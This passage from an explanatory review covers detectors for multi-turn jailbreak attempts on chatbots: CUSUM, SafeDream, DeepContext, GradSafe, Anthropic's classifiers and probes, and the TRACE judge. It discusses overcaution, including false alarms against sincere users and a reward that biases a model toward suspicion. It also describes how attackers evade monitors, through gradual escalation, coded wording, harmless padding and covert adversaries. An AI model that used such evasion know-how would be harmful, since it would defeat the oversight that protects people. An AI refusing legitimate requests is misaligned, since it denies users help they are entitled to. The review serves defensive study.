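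With this baseline, any message that scores above 0.18 raises the sum. Starting from zero, a single message triggers an alarm only if it scores at least 0.82, so one that scores 0.75 after a harmless opening would cross the single-message threshold but not trigger CUSUM. CUSUM could therefore miss an abrupt transition like the one in the phishing example, where only the fifth message is odd. Bourazas notes that factories often run a single-reading test alongside CUSUM, the first to detect sudden large shifts and the second to detect small persistent ones. A score of 0.99 adds 6.1, twice the alarm level, so a classifier that is often overconfident will trigger alarms on single messages.

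### Choosing the baseline

The baseline should lie between the average log-odds of good-faith messages and that of adversarial ones, so that good-faith messages lower the sum on average and adversarial messages raise it. Yan and colleagues instead describe their baseline as the average under harmless conversations. With that setting, harmless steps add zero on average. Because the floor limits how far the sum can fall, random variation makes it drift upward, and a long enough harmless conversation will eventually set off the alarm.

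An approximation that Bourazas takes from the statistician David Siegmund shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the log-odds of successive messages are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and let *d* be the distance by which *k* exceeds their average. The average number of turns before an alarm is then roughly:

(e^(2*dz*) − 2*dz* − 1) / (2*d*²), where *z* = *A* + 1.166

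If *k* equals the average, *d* is zero and the expression approaches *z*². If *k* is below the average, as it should be during an attack, *d* is negative and the expression gives the time to detection. The next table applies the formula with an alarm level of 3 and an adversarial average one standard deviation above the good-faith average.

| Position of *k* | Average turns to a false alarm | Average turns to detect an attack |
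|---|---|---|
| At the good-faith average | 17 | 3.7 |
| Halfway between the averages | 119 | 6.4 |
| At the adversarial average | about 2,070 | 17 |

The first setting detects attacks quickly only because it raises many false alarms. An operator would have to raise its alarm level to about 9.7 to match the halfway setting's average of 119 turns between false alarms. It would then take 10.4 turns to detect an attack, compared with 6.4 for the halfway setting. Halfway is the best choice for normally distributed readings with equal spread.

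Even the halfway setting will eventually raise a false alarm, after 119 turns on average. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag somewhat under 8 percent of ten-turn conversations and a larger share of longer ones. People who keep one chat open all day would therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged than people who start a new one for each task, unless the operator resets the sum from time to time.

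### What Moustakides proved, and what conversations break

CUSUM is well regarded because of a proof that it detects changes quickly. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge methods by their worst-case average delay, which is the average delay after a change, given the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable readings before it. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved an exact result. Among all methods whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ readings, none has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM with its alarm level set to make that average exactly γ.

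Under the theorem's conditions, the delay also grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. For large γ, the delay is about ln γ divided by the average evidence per reading after the change. Squaring γ, say from 200 readings to 40,000, therefore only roughly doubles the delay.

The theorem assumes that the readings are independent, that *f*₀ and *f*₁ are known, and that the new source doesn't depend on the detector's settings, but conversations violate all three assumptions.

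Successive messages are correlated because people stay on a subject. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to run for an average of 200 readings before a false alarm runs for an average of only 38 when each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and add up only the prediction errors, but in a conversation this would also discount an attack that escalates in small, predictable steps.

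The score distributions are unknown, and they differ among good-faith users. A nurse who asks about fatal doses might score 0.30 on every message, because the subject resembles that of an attack. With the settings in the worked example, each message adds 0.65, and the detector raises an alarm at turn 5, even though nothing has changed since turn 1. A stateless detector with a threshold of 0.7 would never have flagged this nurse. Accumulation adds up any steady bias in the scores along with real evidence, so it can cause the most false alarms for sincere people whose work involves sensitive subjects. Comparing each message with the same user's earlier ones would protect the nurse, but it would also let a user with a hidden purpose set a high baseline at the start.

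The third assumption fails because adversarial users adapt. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an opponent who knows γ and keeps the readings after the change close to those before it, and closer as γ grows. If the readings are close enough, the shortest achievable delay grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. Going from 200 readings between false alarms to 40,000 would then multiply the delay by about 200, which would make the detector nearly useless.

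In Ramtin and colleagues' model, an opponent who stays hidden by making the new readings more like the old ones does less damage per reading. A chatbot user who keeps every message almost ordinary likewise gets less forbidden help from each reply and needs more turns. But the comparison is loose, since a few replies that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Adversarial users can also put harmless messages between the ones that matter, which lowers the running total of evidence. The theorem doesn't cover this tactic, because it assumes that every reading after the change comes from the new source.

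CUSUM is still a reasonable method for conversations, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is the best one there, so only tests can show how well it works.

### SafeDream

SafeDream works alongside Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model whose internals can be inspected. After each user message, before the model replies, SafeDream reads a hidden state, a list of 3,584 numbers that the model's nineteenth layer computes while processing the conversation. It measures this state along five fixed directions associated with the model's tendency to refuse, and appends 64 numbers that it has learned to extract. A small neural network converts these 69 numbers into a risk score, and CUSUM adds up the log-odds of the scores.

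SafeDream raises an alarm if the sum reaches the alarm level. If the sum is in an uncertain zone below that level, SafeDream simulates how the next three turns might go. A second network, trained to predict how the 69 numbers change after a user message, generates eight possible futures with messages drawn at random from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. SafeDream continues the cumulative sum through every future and raises the alarm early if the sum ends much higher on average in the attack futures than in the harmless ones.

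This comparison estimates how vulnerable the chatbot is to an attack at that moment, not whether the user is about to attack. A security trainer who has just received a sample phishing message may have brought the chatbot to the same point as a fraudster, and the simulation would give the same result for both.

To measure timeliness, Yan and colleagues had three safety classifiers judge every reply. The compliance point, *c*, is the first turn at which at least two of them call the reply harmful. Detection lead is the number of turns between the alarm and that point:

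Lead = *c* − *t*(alarm)

A positive lead means the alarm came at an earlier turn than the harmful reply. A lead of 0 is still in time for SafeDream, because it decides before the chatbot replies. A negative lead means the alarm came after the harmful reply had gone out.

SafeDream's average lead was 1.20 turns on SafeDialBench, 1.06 on SafeMTData and 1.11 on XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 machine-generated attacks. On XGuard-Train, it detected 88.7 percent of attacks and had a false positive rate of 7.9 percent on good-faith conversations written by a language model. At that rate, a service with a million good-faith conversations a day would wrongly flag 79,000 of them. Five stateless classifiers had average leads between −0.59 and −0.07. TARS, the best of three methods that retrain the chatbot to refuse attacks, had a lead of 0.38 and a false positive rate of 5.9 percent, lower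 than SafeDream's.

SafeDream's average lead of 1.11 turns is substantial for XGuard-Train conversations, which last only about five turns. But the lead depends heavily on how many of the three classifiers must agree that a reply complies. If one is enough, the compliance point moves earlier and the average lead drops to −1.53, meaning the warning comes after compliance. If all three must agree, the lead rises to 1.54. SafeDream stays ahead of the methods compared with it under each definition, so its ranking is more dependable than the claim that it warns before harm occurs. The classifiers also judged each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, so they could miss a reply that is harmful only in combination with earlier ones. An alternative target that avoids this problem is the closure turn, the first turn at which the replies together would be enough to carry out the harm.

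Detection lead means little without the false positive rate. A detector that raised an alarm at the first message of every conversation would have the longest possible lead. The researchers' ablations, tests in which they removed or changed one part of the system at a time, show the trade-off on XGuard-Train:

| Version | Lead | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
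| No CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| No simulated futures | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Attack futures only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| No prediction network | 0.30 | 83.0% | 9.8% |
| No fixed safety directions | 0.33 | 78.8% | 15.5% |

Without CUSUM, the system catches more attacks and catches them earlier, but it wrongly flags 13.8 percent of good-faith conversations instead of 7.9 percent. Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM suppresses false alarms. A higher threshold on the unaccumulated scores would also do that, and the system would likewise catch fewer attacks and catch them later. To isolate CUSUM's contribution, the researchers would have to compare how many attacks the two versions catch at the same false positive rate.

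Simulating only attack futures more than triples the false positive rate, to 25.6 percent. A simulated attack would raise the sum in many harmless conversations too, so SafeDream needs the harmless futures for comparison. Removing the simulated futures altogether also raises the false positive rate, to 10.2 percent, which is harder to explain. Under SafeDream's decision rule, the simulation can add alarms but never cancel one, so removing it should lower the rate or leave it unchanged. The version without simulation must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in its thresholds or its training, since the complete system also uses simulated futures to train the network that produces the risk score.

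### When a single threshold is enough

SafeDream calculates each turn's risk score from a hidden state that the model computes from the whole conversation so far. A suspicious message at turn 3 can therefore raise the scores at turns 3, 4 and 5, and CUSUM will count the same evidence three times. Adding up the scores may be unnecessary if each one already reflects the history.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simpler rule of this kind on conversations in which people hired to find faults in a chatbot tried to get harmful replies. At each turn they gave Llama Guard the conversation so far, and they raised an alarm the first time its score crossed a fixed threshold. They did not test CUSUM, but they compared this rule with two versions of a sequential hypothesis test, which learns what scores to expect at each turn and adds up the evidence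 from them.

The researchers chose the threshold from conversations whose outcome they knew. Suppose that an operator has *n* good-faith conversations and that a candidate threshold wrongly flags *m* of them. The operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate. With 99 conversations and ε = 0.05, the threshold may flag at most four. The false positive rate on new conversations will then average no more than 5 percent over repeated draws of the 99, provided that the new conversations resemble the old ones. Unlike Moustakides's theorem, this guarantee doesn't require independent turns or known distributions. Adversarial users can't undermine it either, because it concerns only good-faith conversations, though they can still lower the recall. It would fail if the good-faith users changed, for instance if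 a chatbot tested on office workers became popular with nurses.

On the multi-turn conversations, one of the sequential tests caught the most attacks, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier. Part of that advantage may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged it only over the attacks each method caught, so a method that also catches slow, difficult attacks can look slower. The experiment shows that a well-chosen threshold can compete with the sequential tests when the score is based on the whole conversation. Accumulating evidence may still help when each score is based on a single message, because a threshold can't combine scores from different turns.

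The quality of the score limited every method. With Llama Guard, which Meta hadn't trained for this task, recall on the multi-turn conversations stayed below 80 percent even when the researchers tolerated many false alarms. Recall was close to 100 percent on a second dataset, of single exchanges monitored word by word, where they used a classifier trained for that purpose.

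## Classifiers trained on whole conversations and on the chatbot's internal states

A classifier can learn from labelled examples how conversations develop, instead of combining the scores of single messages by a fixed rule. Researchers first trained such classifiers to forecast which discussions between people would end in a personal attack.

### Forecasting hostility between people

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, collected 1,270 conversations from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. All of them began politely, but half later led to a personal attack. The researchers paired each conversation that led to an attack with one from the same page that stayed calm, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by learning that some topics, such as politics, cause more arguments. The classifier saw only the first comment and the first reply of each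 conversation, and had to pick the one in each pair that would turn hostile.

The classifier relied mainly on signs of politeness. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common before attacks, while greetings, thanks and hedges were more common in conversations that stayed calm. It picked correctly 61.6 percent of the time, or 64.9 percent with a toxicity score added, where guessing would give 50 percent. Human volunteers reached 72 percent.

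*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduced CRAFT, a model that updates its forecast of whether an attack is coming after every comment. One neural network turns each comment into a vector, and another uses these vectors to update a running summary of the conversation. The researchers had too few labelled conversations to teach CRAFT how discussions normally go, so they first trained it to generate replies in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. It then forecast attacks with 66.5 percent accuracy, on average three comments ahead, but it also flagged 44.1 percent of the calm conversations. Shuffling the comments before an alarm removed the alarm in about a fifth of cases, so the model made some use of their order.

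Larger models have improved on this only modestly. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on conversations from a Reddit debating forum. The best had an accuracy of 71.0 percent and a false positive rate of 34.2 percent.

People raise fewer false alarms than models do. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and decided after each whether to raise an alarm or read on. In their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model. They wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of the calm conversations, compared with the model's 36.2 percent, but caught only 55.6 percent of the hostile ones.

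The volunteers seem to have recognised many quarrels that were about to calm down. The model's risk estimate fell immediately after 61 percent of its own alarms but only 24 percent of theirs. They weren't simply waiting for stronger signs of trouble, because the estimate averaged 0.61 when they raised an alarm and 0.72 when the model did. The sample was small, at 84 conversations.

Open hostility is easier to detect than a concealed purpose. Readers can see a personal attack in the text, so they can label it and check whether a forecast was right, but a user's adversarial purpose may never become visible. People who are getting angry also tend to show it, and Zhang and colleagues found warning signs in the replies of the eventual victims too. Someone with a hidden purpose can choose words that avoid suspicion, and a chatbot's replies don't show growing anger.

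Reported scores for chatbot detectors are nevertheless much higher than for these forecasters, largely because the detectors' tests are easier. The forecasting tests match conversations by topic and never show the model the attack itself. Tests of chatbot detectors often compare attacks with conversations on unrelated subjects, and the detector may see the harmful request.

### Joining all the messages into one text

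The simplest classifier for whole conversations takes all the messages as one long text and outputs one probability. It is usually a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots are built on. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer it compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the length. In an example from Hu and colleagues, 24 messages of 256 tokens each make a text of 6,144 tokens, which requires

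6,144² = 37,748,736

comparisons per layer. A conversation twice as long requires four times as many.

A detector may read only part of a conversation to save computation, and some classifiers also have a fixed limit on input length. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, tested BAGEL, a group of small classifiers that can read at most 512 tokens, on 2,400 conversations in two ways. One joined all the turns and cut the text to 512 tokens, and the other scored each turn separately and flagged the conversation if any turn looked malicious.

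With five classifiers voting, the version that joined the turns caught 89.4 percent of attacks but flagged 74.8 percent of harmless conversations. The version that scored turns separately caught 94.6 percent and flagged 89.4 percent. The F1 scores were 0.66 and 0.65, and the paper's figures imply that flagging every conversation would also have scored about 0.65.

BAGEL's classifiers were trained only on single messages, which explains part of this failure. Scoring each turn separately also gives a harmless conversation several chances to cause a false alarm. In another test, BAGEL wrongly flagged 30.7 percent of harmless single messages. If errors were independent, it would flag a conversation of five such messages 1 − 0.693⁵, or 84 percent, of the time.

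Cutting off the early turns can hide an attack. Without the first message of the phishing example, a detector can't detect that the fifth doesn't fit the stated purpose. It can also hurt sincere users, because a novelist who explained the plot at the start may later seem to be asking about poisons for no reason. When Hu and colleagues gave a large language model only the last four messages of each conversation, it detected 36.2 percent of the attacks.

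Giving a model the whole conversation doesn't reliably help either. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models either the full conversation or only the last five turns. None did better with the full conversation, and Llama Guard 4's F1 was lower (0.42, compared with 0.51 for the last five turns). Like Sheta and colleagues, the researchers suspect that the harmless turns dilute the signal.

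### DeepContext's recurrent memory

Albrethsen and colleagues work for Highflame, a security vendor, and their detector, DeepContext, avoids rereading the conversation by keeping a memory of it. Its input at each turn is the new user message, which a small language model converts into a vector *e*ₜ, giving more weight to words that matter for detecting attacks. The memory *h*ₜ is a list of 2,048 numbers. A gated recurrent unit, a standard kind of neural network for sequences, updates it after every message:

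*z*ₜ = σ(*W*₁*e*ₜ + *U*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₁)

*s*ₜ = σ(*W*₂*e*ₜ + *U*₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂)

*q*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃*e*ₜ + *U*₃(*s*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁) + *b*₃)

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ ⊙ *q*ₜ

The network learns the values of *W*, *U* and *b* in training. The function σ produces numbers between 0 and 1, tanh produces numbers between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network first computes a candidate memory, *q*ₜ, from the message and the parts of the old memory that the reset gate, *s*ₜ, lets through. The update gate, *z*ₜ, then sets how much of each entry in the old memory the candidate replaces, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

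A final classifier takes the memory and *e*ₜ as input and outputs the probability that the conversation is harmful. Because its input includes the current message directly, it can catch a blatant request without any history. Like CUSUM, DeepContext carries evidence forward using the same amount of computation for each message, but it learned what to remember from 437,058 training examples instead of adding up scores by a fixed formula.

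Highflame tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. Recall was 83 percent and precision 86 percent, which works out to about 28 false alarms, or a false positive rate of roughly 3.5 percent. The F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the other detectors. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor, too little for a user to notice, and 474 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

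The comparison with other products calls for some caution. Highflame has a commercial interest in it, and the paper gives the delay of one competitor, Granite Guardian, as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another. Three of the collections that supplied test conversations also supplied training data, although the individual samples were different.

A fixed-size memory can also lose early evidence. If the update gate for one entry is 0.3 at every turn, only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, of the entry's original value is left after ten turns. The network can learn to keep the gate nearly closed during harmless messages, but an attacker who adds enough small talk may still cause the early evidence to fade. The tests provide little evidence of how well the network handles long good-faith conversations, because half of the harmless ones had four turns or fewer and none had more than 18.

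DeepContext also wrongly flags some sincere programmers. Some of its false alarms came from function calling, in which a chatbot operates other software. The researchers think the detector mistakes complicated technical instructions for attempts to inject malicious code.

### The hierarchical transformer

Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, another security vendor, built a detector that compares different parts of a conversation, as a transformer does, but makes far fewer comparisons. Its input is the latest 24 messages, counting both the user's and the chatbot's, each labeled with its speaker and cut to 256 tokens.

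At the first level, a language model reads each message separately and produces a summary vector for each message and a vector for each token. This takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer (24 × 256²), one twenty-fourth as many as the joined text would take. At the second level, a small transformer compares the summaries and can look up individual tokens in any message. The output is a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

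The false positive rate was 2.8 percent, alongside the precision of 95.9 percent and recall of 92.1 percent reported earlier. The researchers also tested versions with parts of the second level removed.

| Second level | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks up tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

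Most of the gain in recall comes from comparing messages with one another, which supports the idea that the relationships between messages reveal multi-turn attacks. Looking up the exact words nearly halves the false alarms, probably because an ordinary lesson can develop like an attack but uses different words. Averaging the summaries catches the fewest attacks because many harmless messages dilute the few revealing ones.

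The detector sees only the last 24 messages, or twelve turns, so it misses the beginning of a longer conversation, including any purpose the user stated there. Some test conversations had up to 102 messages, but the overall figures don't show how well the detector did on the longer ones. It also has a limit of 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so it may never see an instruction hidden deep in a long pasted email.

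How early the detector would notice an attack is also unclear. Hu and colleagues scored each test conversation as a whole, leaving out only the chatbot's last reply. They describe how the detector could produce a score after every message but report no results for unfinished conversations. A recall of 92.1 percent therefore doesn't mean that the detector would catch 92.1 percent of attacks before a harmful reply.

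The training labels cause another problem. A conversation was labelled a jailbreak only if the chatbot gave a harmful reply, so a conversation in which the chatbot refused every attack was labelled safe. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognise harmful replies, and it could give a low score to a user whose attacks have not yet succeeded.

### Detectors that read gradients

An operator who controls the chatbot's model can also examine what happens inside it. As the model processes text, each layer computes activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. SafeDream's hidden states are activations. Another internal signal is the gradient, which shows how the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) would have to change to make a given output more or less likely.

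GradSafe, a detector designed for single messages, adds the word "Sure" after the user's message, as if the model had begun to comply. It then computes the gradient for a small set of parameters that are important for safety. When a request is harmful, making "Sure" more likely tends to require similar changes whatever the subject. GradSafe averages the gradients of known harmful requests into a reference direction, **g**, and measures how closely a new message matches it:

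score = cos(gradient for the message followed by "Sure", **g**)

The method needs no reply from the chatbot, so it can act before any harm is done.

In September 2026, Sheta and colleagues tested the GradSafe detector on conversations. They scored groups of neighbouring user messages and kept the highest score. In distinguishing human-written attacks from real harmless conversations, the AUROC fell from 0.81 when they scored each message separately to 0.74 when they scored all the user's messages together. Scoring messages separately caught only 51 percent of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10 percent.

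The detector failed on 149 successful attacks that a program had produced with the Crescendo method. Its AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance. For groups of three messages it was 0.31, so ordinary conversations usually scored higher than the attacks. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the detector would then miss the human-written attacks.

Sheta and colleagues give a plausible explanation. The Crescendo messages were calm and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the chatbot's replies, which the detector didn't read. Real users sometimes write emotional messages or discuss sensitive subjects. They tried subtracting the signal of the surrounding conversation, removing directions typical of harmless messages, and building the reference from multi-turn attacks. None of these changes improved the results, so the signals of harmless conversations and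 attacks seem to overlap.

### Comparing conversations with known examples

Qiu and Li published a simpler method in November 2026, in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. Their detector uses a separate encoder instead of reading the chatbot's own states. They trained the encoder to place harmful texts close together and away from harmless ones. They then sorted each class into clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a prototype, or typical example.

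To score a new text, the detector measures its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and to the nearest benign one, *d*ᵦ:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^((*d*ₕ − *d*ᵦ)/*T*))

The setting *T* controls how sharply the score changes with the difference in distance. With *T* = 0.1, a text at a distance of 0.2 from a harmful prototype and 0.5 from a benign one would score 0.95.

Qiu and Li tested the method on 896 conversations, 568 of them harmful. In the harmful ones, the attackers had replaced words according to a code and spread their instructions over several messages. The detector scored the conversation at every user message and flagged it if any score was too high. Giving the detector all the user's messages so far, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of benign conversations it wrongly flagged from 168 of 328 (51 percent) to 72 (22 percent), and the number of attacks it missed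 from 36 to 24.

Including the conversation history helped here, but it weakened GradSafe in the main test by Sheta and colleagues. The kind of attack probably explains part of the difference, since a coded message makes sense only with the instructions for reading it. Qiu and Li had also chosen their threshold using complete prompts, and a conversation's history looks more like a complete prompt as it grows. The effect of adding context may therefore depend on both the attack and the texts used to choose the detector's threshold.

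A false positive rate of 22 percent is still too high for most uses, and the experiment covers only one unusual family of attacks. The rate was 11 percent when the detector scored each complete prompt once. A conventional classifier using the same encoder also did well on complete prompts but flagged every conversation when it scored them message by message, so a threshold that works on finished texts can be useless on unfinished ones.

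### Anthropic's classifiers and probes

Anthropic's work shows how a company can combine text classifiers with internal signals in a large chatbot service. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the chatbot's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, not the document that describes Claude's behaviour.

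In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the separate checking of messages and replies. If a user persuades the chatbot to refer to chemicals by harmless code names, a classifier that checks only the reply may not flag it. To counter this, the researchers built an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message and then repeatedly checks the reply, along with the preceding conversation, as the chatbot writes it. This made the attacks harder but required 50% more computation.

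To reduce the cost, they added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

Here *a*ₜ contains the activations from all the model's layers at token *t*. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a medium-sized open model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

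The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words and only one of them may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared beginning, although nothing is wrong with it yet. The same problem affects any detector that must act before a conversation is over.

Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's current score, in log-odds, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. This penalises the probe only slightly for giving a low score to the harmless beginning of an exchange that later turns harmful, but heavily for giving a high score in an entirely harmless exchange. They also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

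In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes more compute to run. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This works better than using either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers paid people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about weapons. They called an attack high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of these with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four versions of the system and shows how much computation each uses relative to the oldest.

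| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Queries refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems had too few successful attacks to rank them against each other. Together they had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. This is fairly good evidence that judging replies in context helps, although the questions and the rewards for attackers changed between tests. No one found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system.

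The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which Anthropic recorded what the system would have refused. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the larger classifier. The paper compares the 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for the system published in 2025. The improvement is smaller against Anthropic's newer version of that older design, which refused 0.073 percent, and two of the systems without a probe refused less than the final one did. The probe's main advantage is that it needs little computation.

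Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so the refusal rate can differ from the false positive rate. But nearly all users are presumably in good faith, so the share of good-faith queries refused can't be much above 0.05 percent. At that rate per query, a conversation with 20 queries could have up to about a 1 percent chance of a refusal. People who work in science may face a higher risk, because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

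The low rate also depends on the narrow subject. The system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most users never mention. It can also classify a reply by its content without determining whether the user is sincere, because detailed instructions for such a weapon are dangerous no matter who has them. A phishing message, by contrast, can be used for a training exercise or a fraud.

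## Using a language model to judge the conversation

An operator can also give the transcript to a language model, with written instructions, and ask whether the user is adversarial. The instructions describe what the operator forbids, what counts as evidence, and what form the answer should take, such as a score, a category of harm and a sentence of explanation. This model, called a judge here, can be a separate program or the chatbot itself.

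A judge can weigh context that is hard to express as a formula. In the phishing example, it might cite the fifth turn as the reason for its verdict, because a staff exercise has no use for a message to an outsider. A human reviewer could then check that reason. The operator can also change the policy by editing the instructions, for instance to say that exercises may include contractors, whereas a trained classifier would need new examples.

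The model behind a chatbot may be better at judging a conversation than its replies suggest. *THRD* builds on earlier evidence that language models identify harmful content more reliably when they evaluate text than when they write it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that general-purpose models detected misuse relatively well with only a basic prompt.

### TRACE's two readings

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to write an assessment of the whole conversation before each of its answers. The user sees only the answer.

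The model first looks for cues, which are signs of manipulation from a fixed list of eleven. The list includes emotional pressure, gradual narrowing towards harmful detail, and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. Sincere users do many of these things too, and the instructions partly allow for that. A claim of authority counts only if the user offers it as a reason to relax the rules, and a research purpose counts only if the request would be worrying without it. But repeated rewording after refusals counts as strong evidence of adversarial use, although sincere users often reword requests that a chatbot has misunderstood.

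The model then writes an argument for the strongest innocent reading of the conversation and another for the strongest adversarial one, and rates the plausibility of each reading from 1 to 10. It bases the innocent rating on whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order. It bases the adversarial rating on whether the conversation contains evidence for that reading or is only consistent with it. The idea comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts compare competing explanations before choosing one.

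The two ratings are independent. Ratings of 7 and 7 would mean good evidence for both readings, and ratings of 2 and 2 would mean little evidence for either. A single probability might be 0.5 in both cases.

Next, the model gives the conversation a score from 1 to 5, which determines what it does.

| Score | Conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Answer fully |
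| 3 | Heading towards harm, but a normal answer would still be safe | Give general help without operational detail |
| 4 | Disguised request for something harmful | Decline or redirect |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline or redirect |

The model chooses the score with the help of two tests instead of applying a formula to the two ratings. The score should be at least 3 if the messages together reveal a harmful direction that no single message would. It should be 4 if an ordinary helpful answer to the latest message would contain harmful material.

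### The method applied to the phishing example

The ratings below are invented, but they follow TRACE's instructions. The last row is the variant in which the trainer's colleague has received a targeted message.

| Latest message | Innocent | Adversarial | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 4: a sample for all staff | 9 | 2 | 2 | Answer fully |
| Turn 5: a version for a named outsider | 4 | 7 | 4 | Decline or redirect |
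| Turn 5 instead: how criminals choose a victim | 8 | 3 | 2 | Answer fully |

The best innocent reading of the request about the outsider is that this person is a contractor who has agreed to take part. On the adversarial reading, the user has a convincing sample and now wants to use it on a real person. The conversation contains evidence for the adversarial reading, because changing the recipient would help a fraudster but not the course. The score is 4 rather than 3 because the natural answer is a ready-to-send phishing message. TRACE's instructions call for a related alternative where a useful one exists, so the chatbot could explain how firms include consenting contractors in an exercise.

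If the user then explains that the person is a contractor, the model reassesses the whole conversation, and the score can fall. Having the model argue for both readings makes it consider that explanation before it refuses, but can't establish whether the contractor exists.

### Training and results

Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 multi-turn attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a model assessment for every user message, and Llama first learned to imitate these. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight attempts at each reply and learns to favour the ones that earn more reward. The total reward is a weighted sum:

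*R* = 0.3 *R*(score) + 0.2 *R*(cues) + 0.5 *R*(behaviour)

The score reward is 1 if the model's score matches Claude's. It is −0.2 if the score is one point too high, −0.4 if it is one point too low, and −1 if it is off by two or more. Because scoring too high by one point is penalized less than scoring too low, the model learns to err on the side of suspicion. The researchers reserve the full penalty for larger errors because these change the model's action, but a one-point error can too. If the model gives a sincere user a 3 instead of a 2, it withholds detail the user should have received, and the penalty is only 0.2.

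The cue reward compares the model's list of cues with Claude's:

*R*(cues) = (correct − 0.5 × (missed + invented)) / number of cues in Claude's list

Suppose Claude listed two cues, and the model found one, missed the other, and added one that wasn't there. The reward is (1 − 0.5 × 2) / 2, or 0. If Claude listed no cues, the model earns 1 for an empty list and loses 0.5 for each cue it invents. Under both formulas, the reward is at least −1.

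The behaviour reward depends mainly on another small model, Qwen3-8B, which checks whether the reply suits the action Claude chose. The reward penalises refusing a request that deserved an answer as heavily as giving a harmful reply. Very short answers earn less, which discourages the model being trained from giving empty answers to avoid risk.

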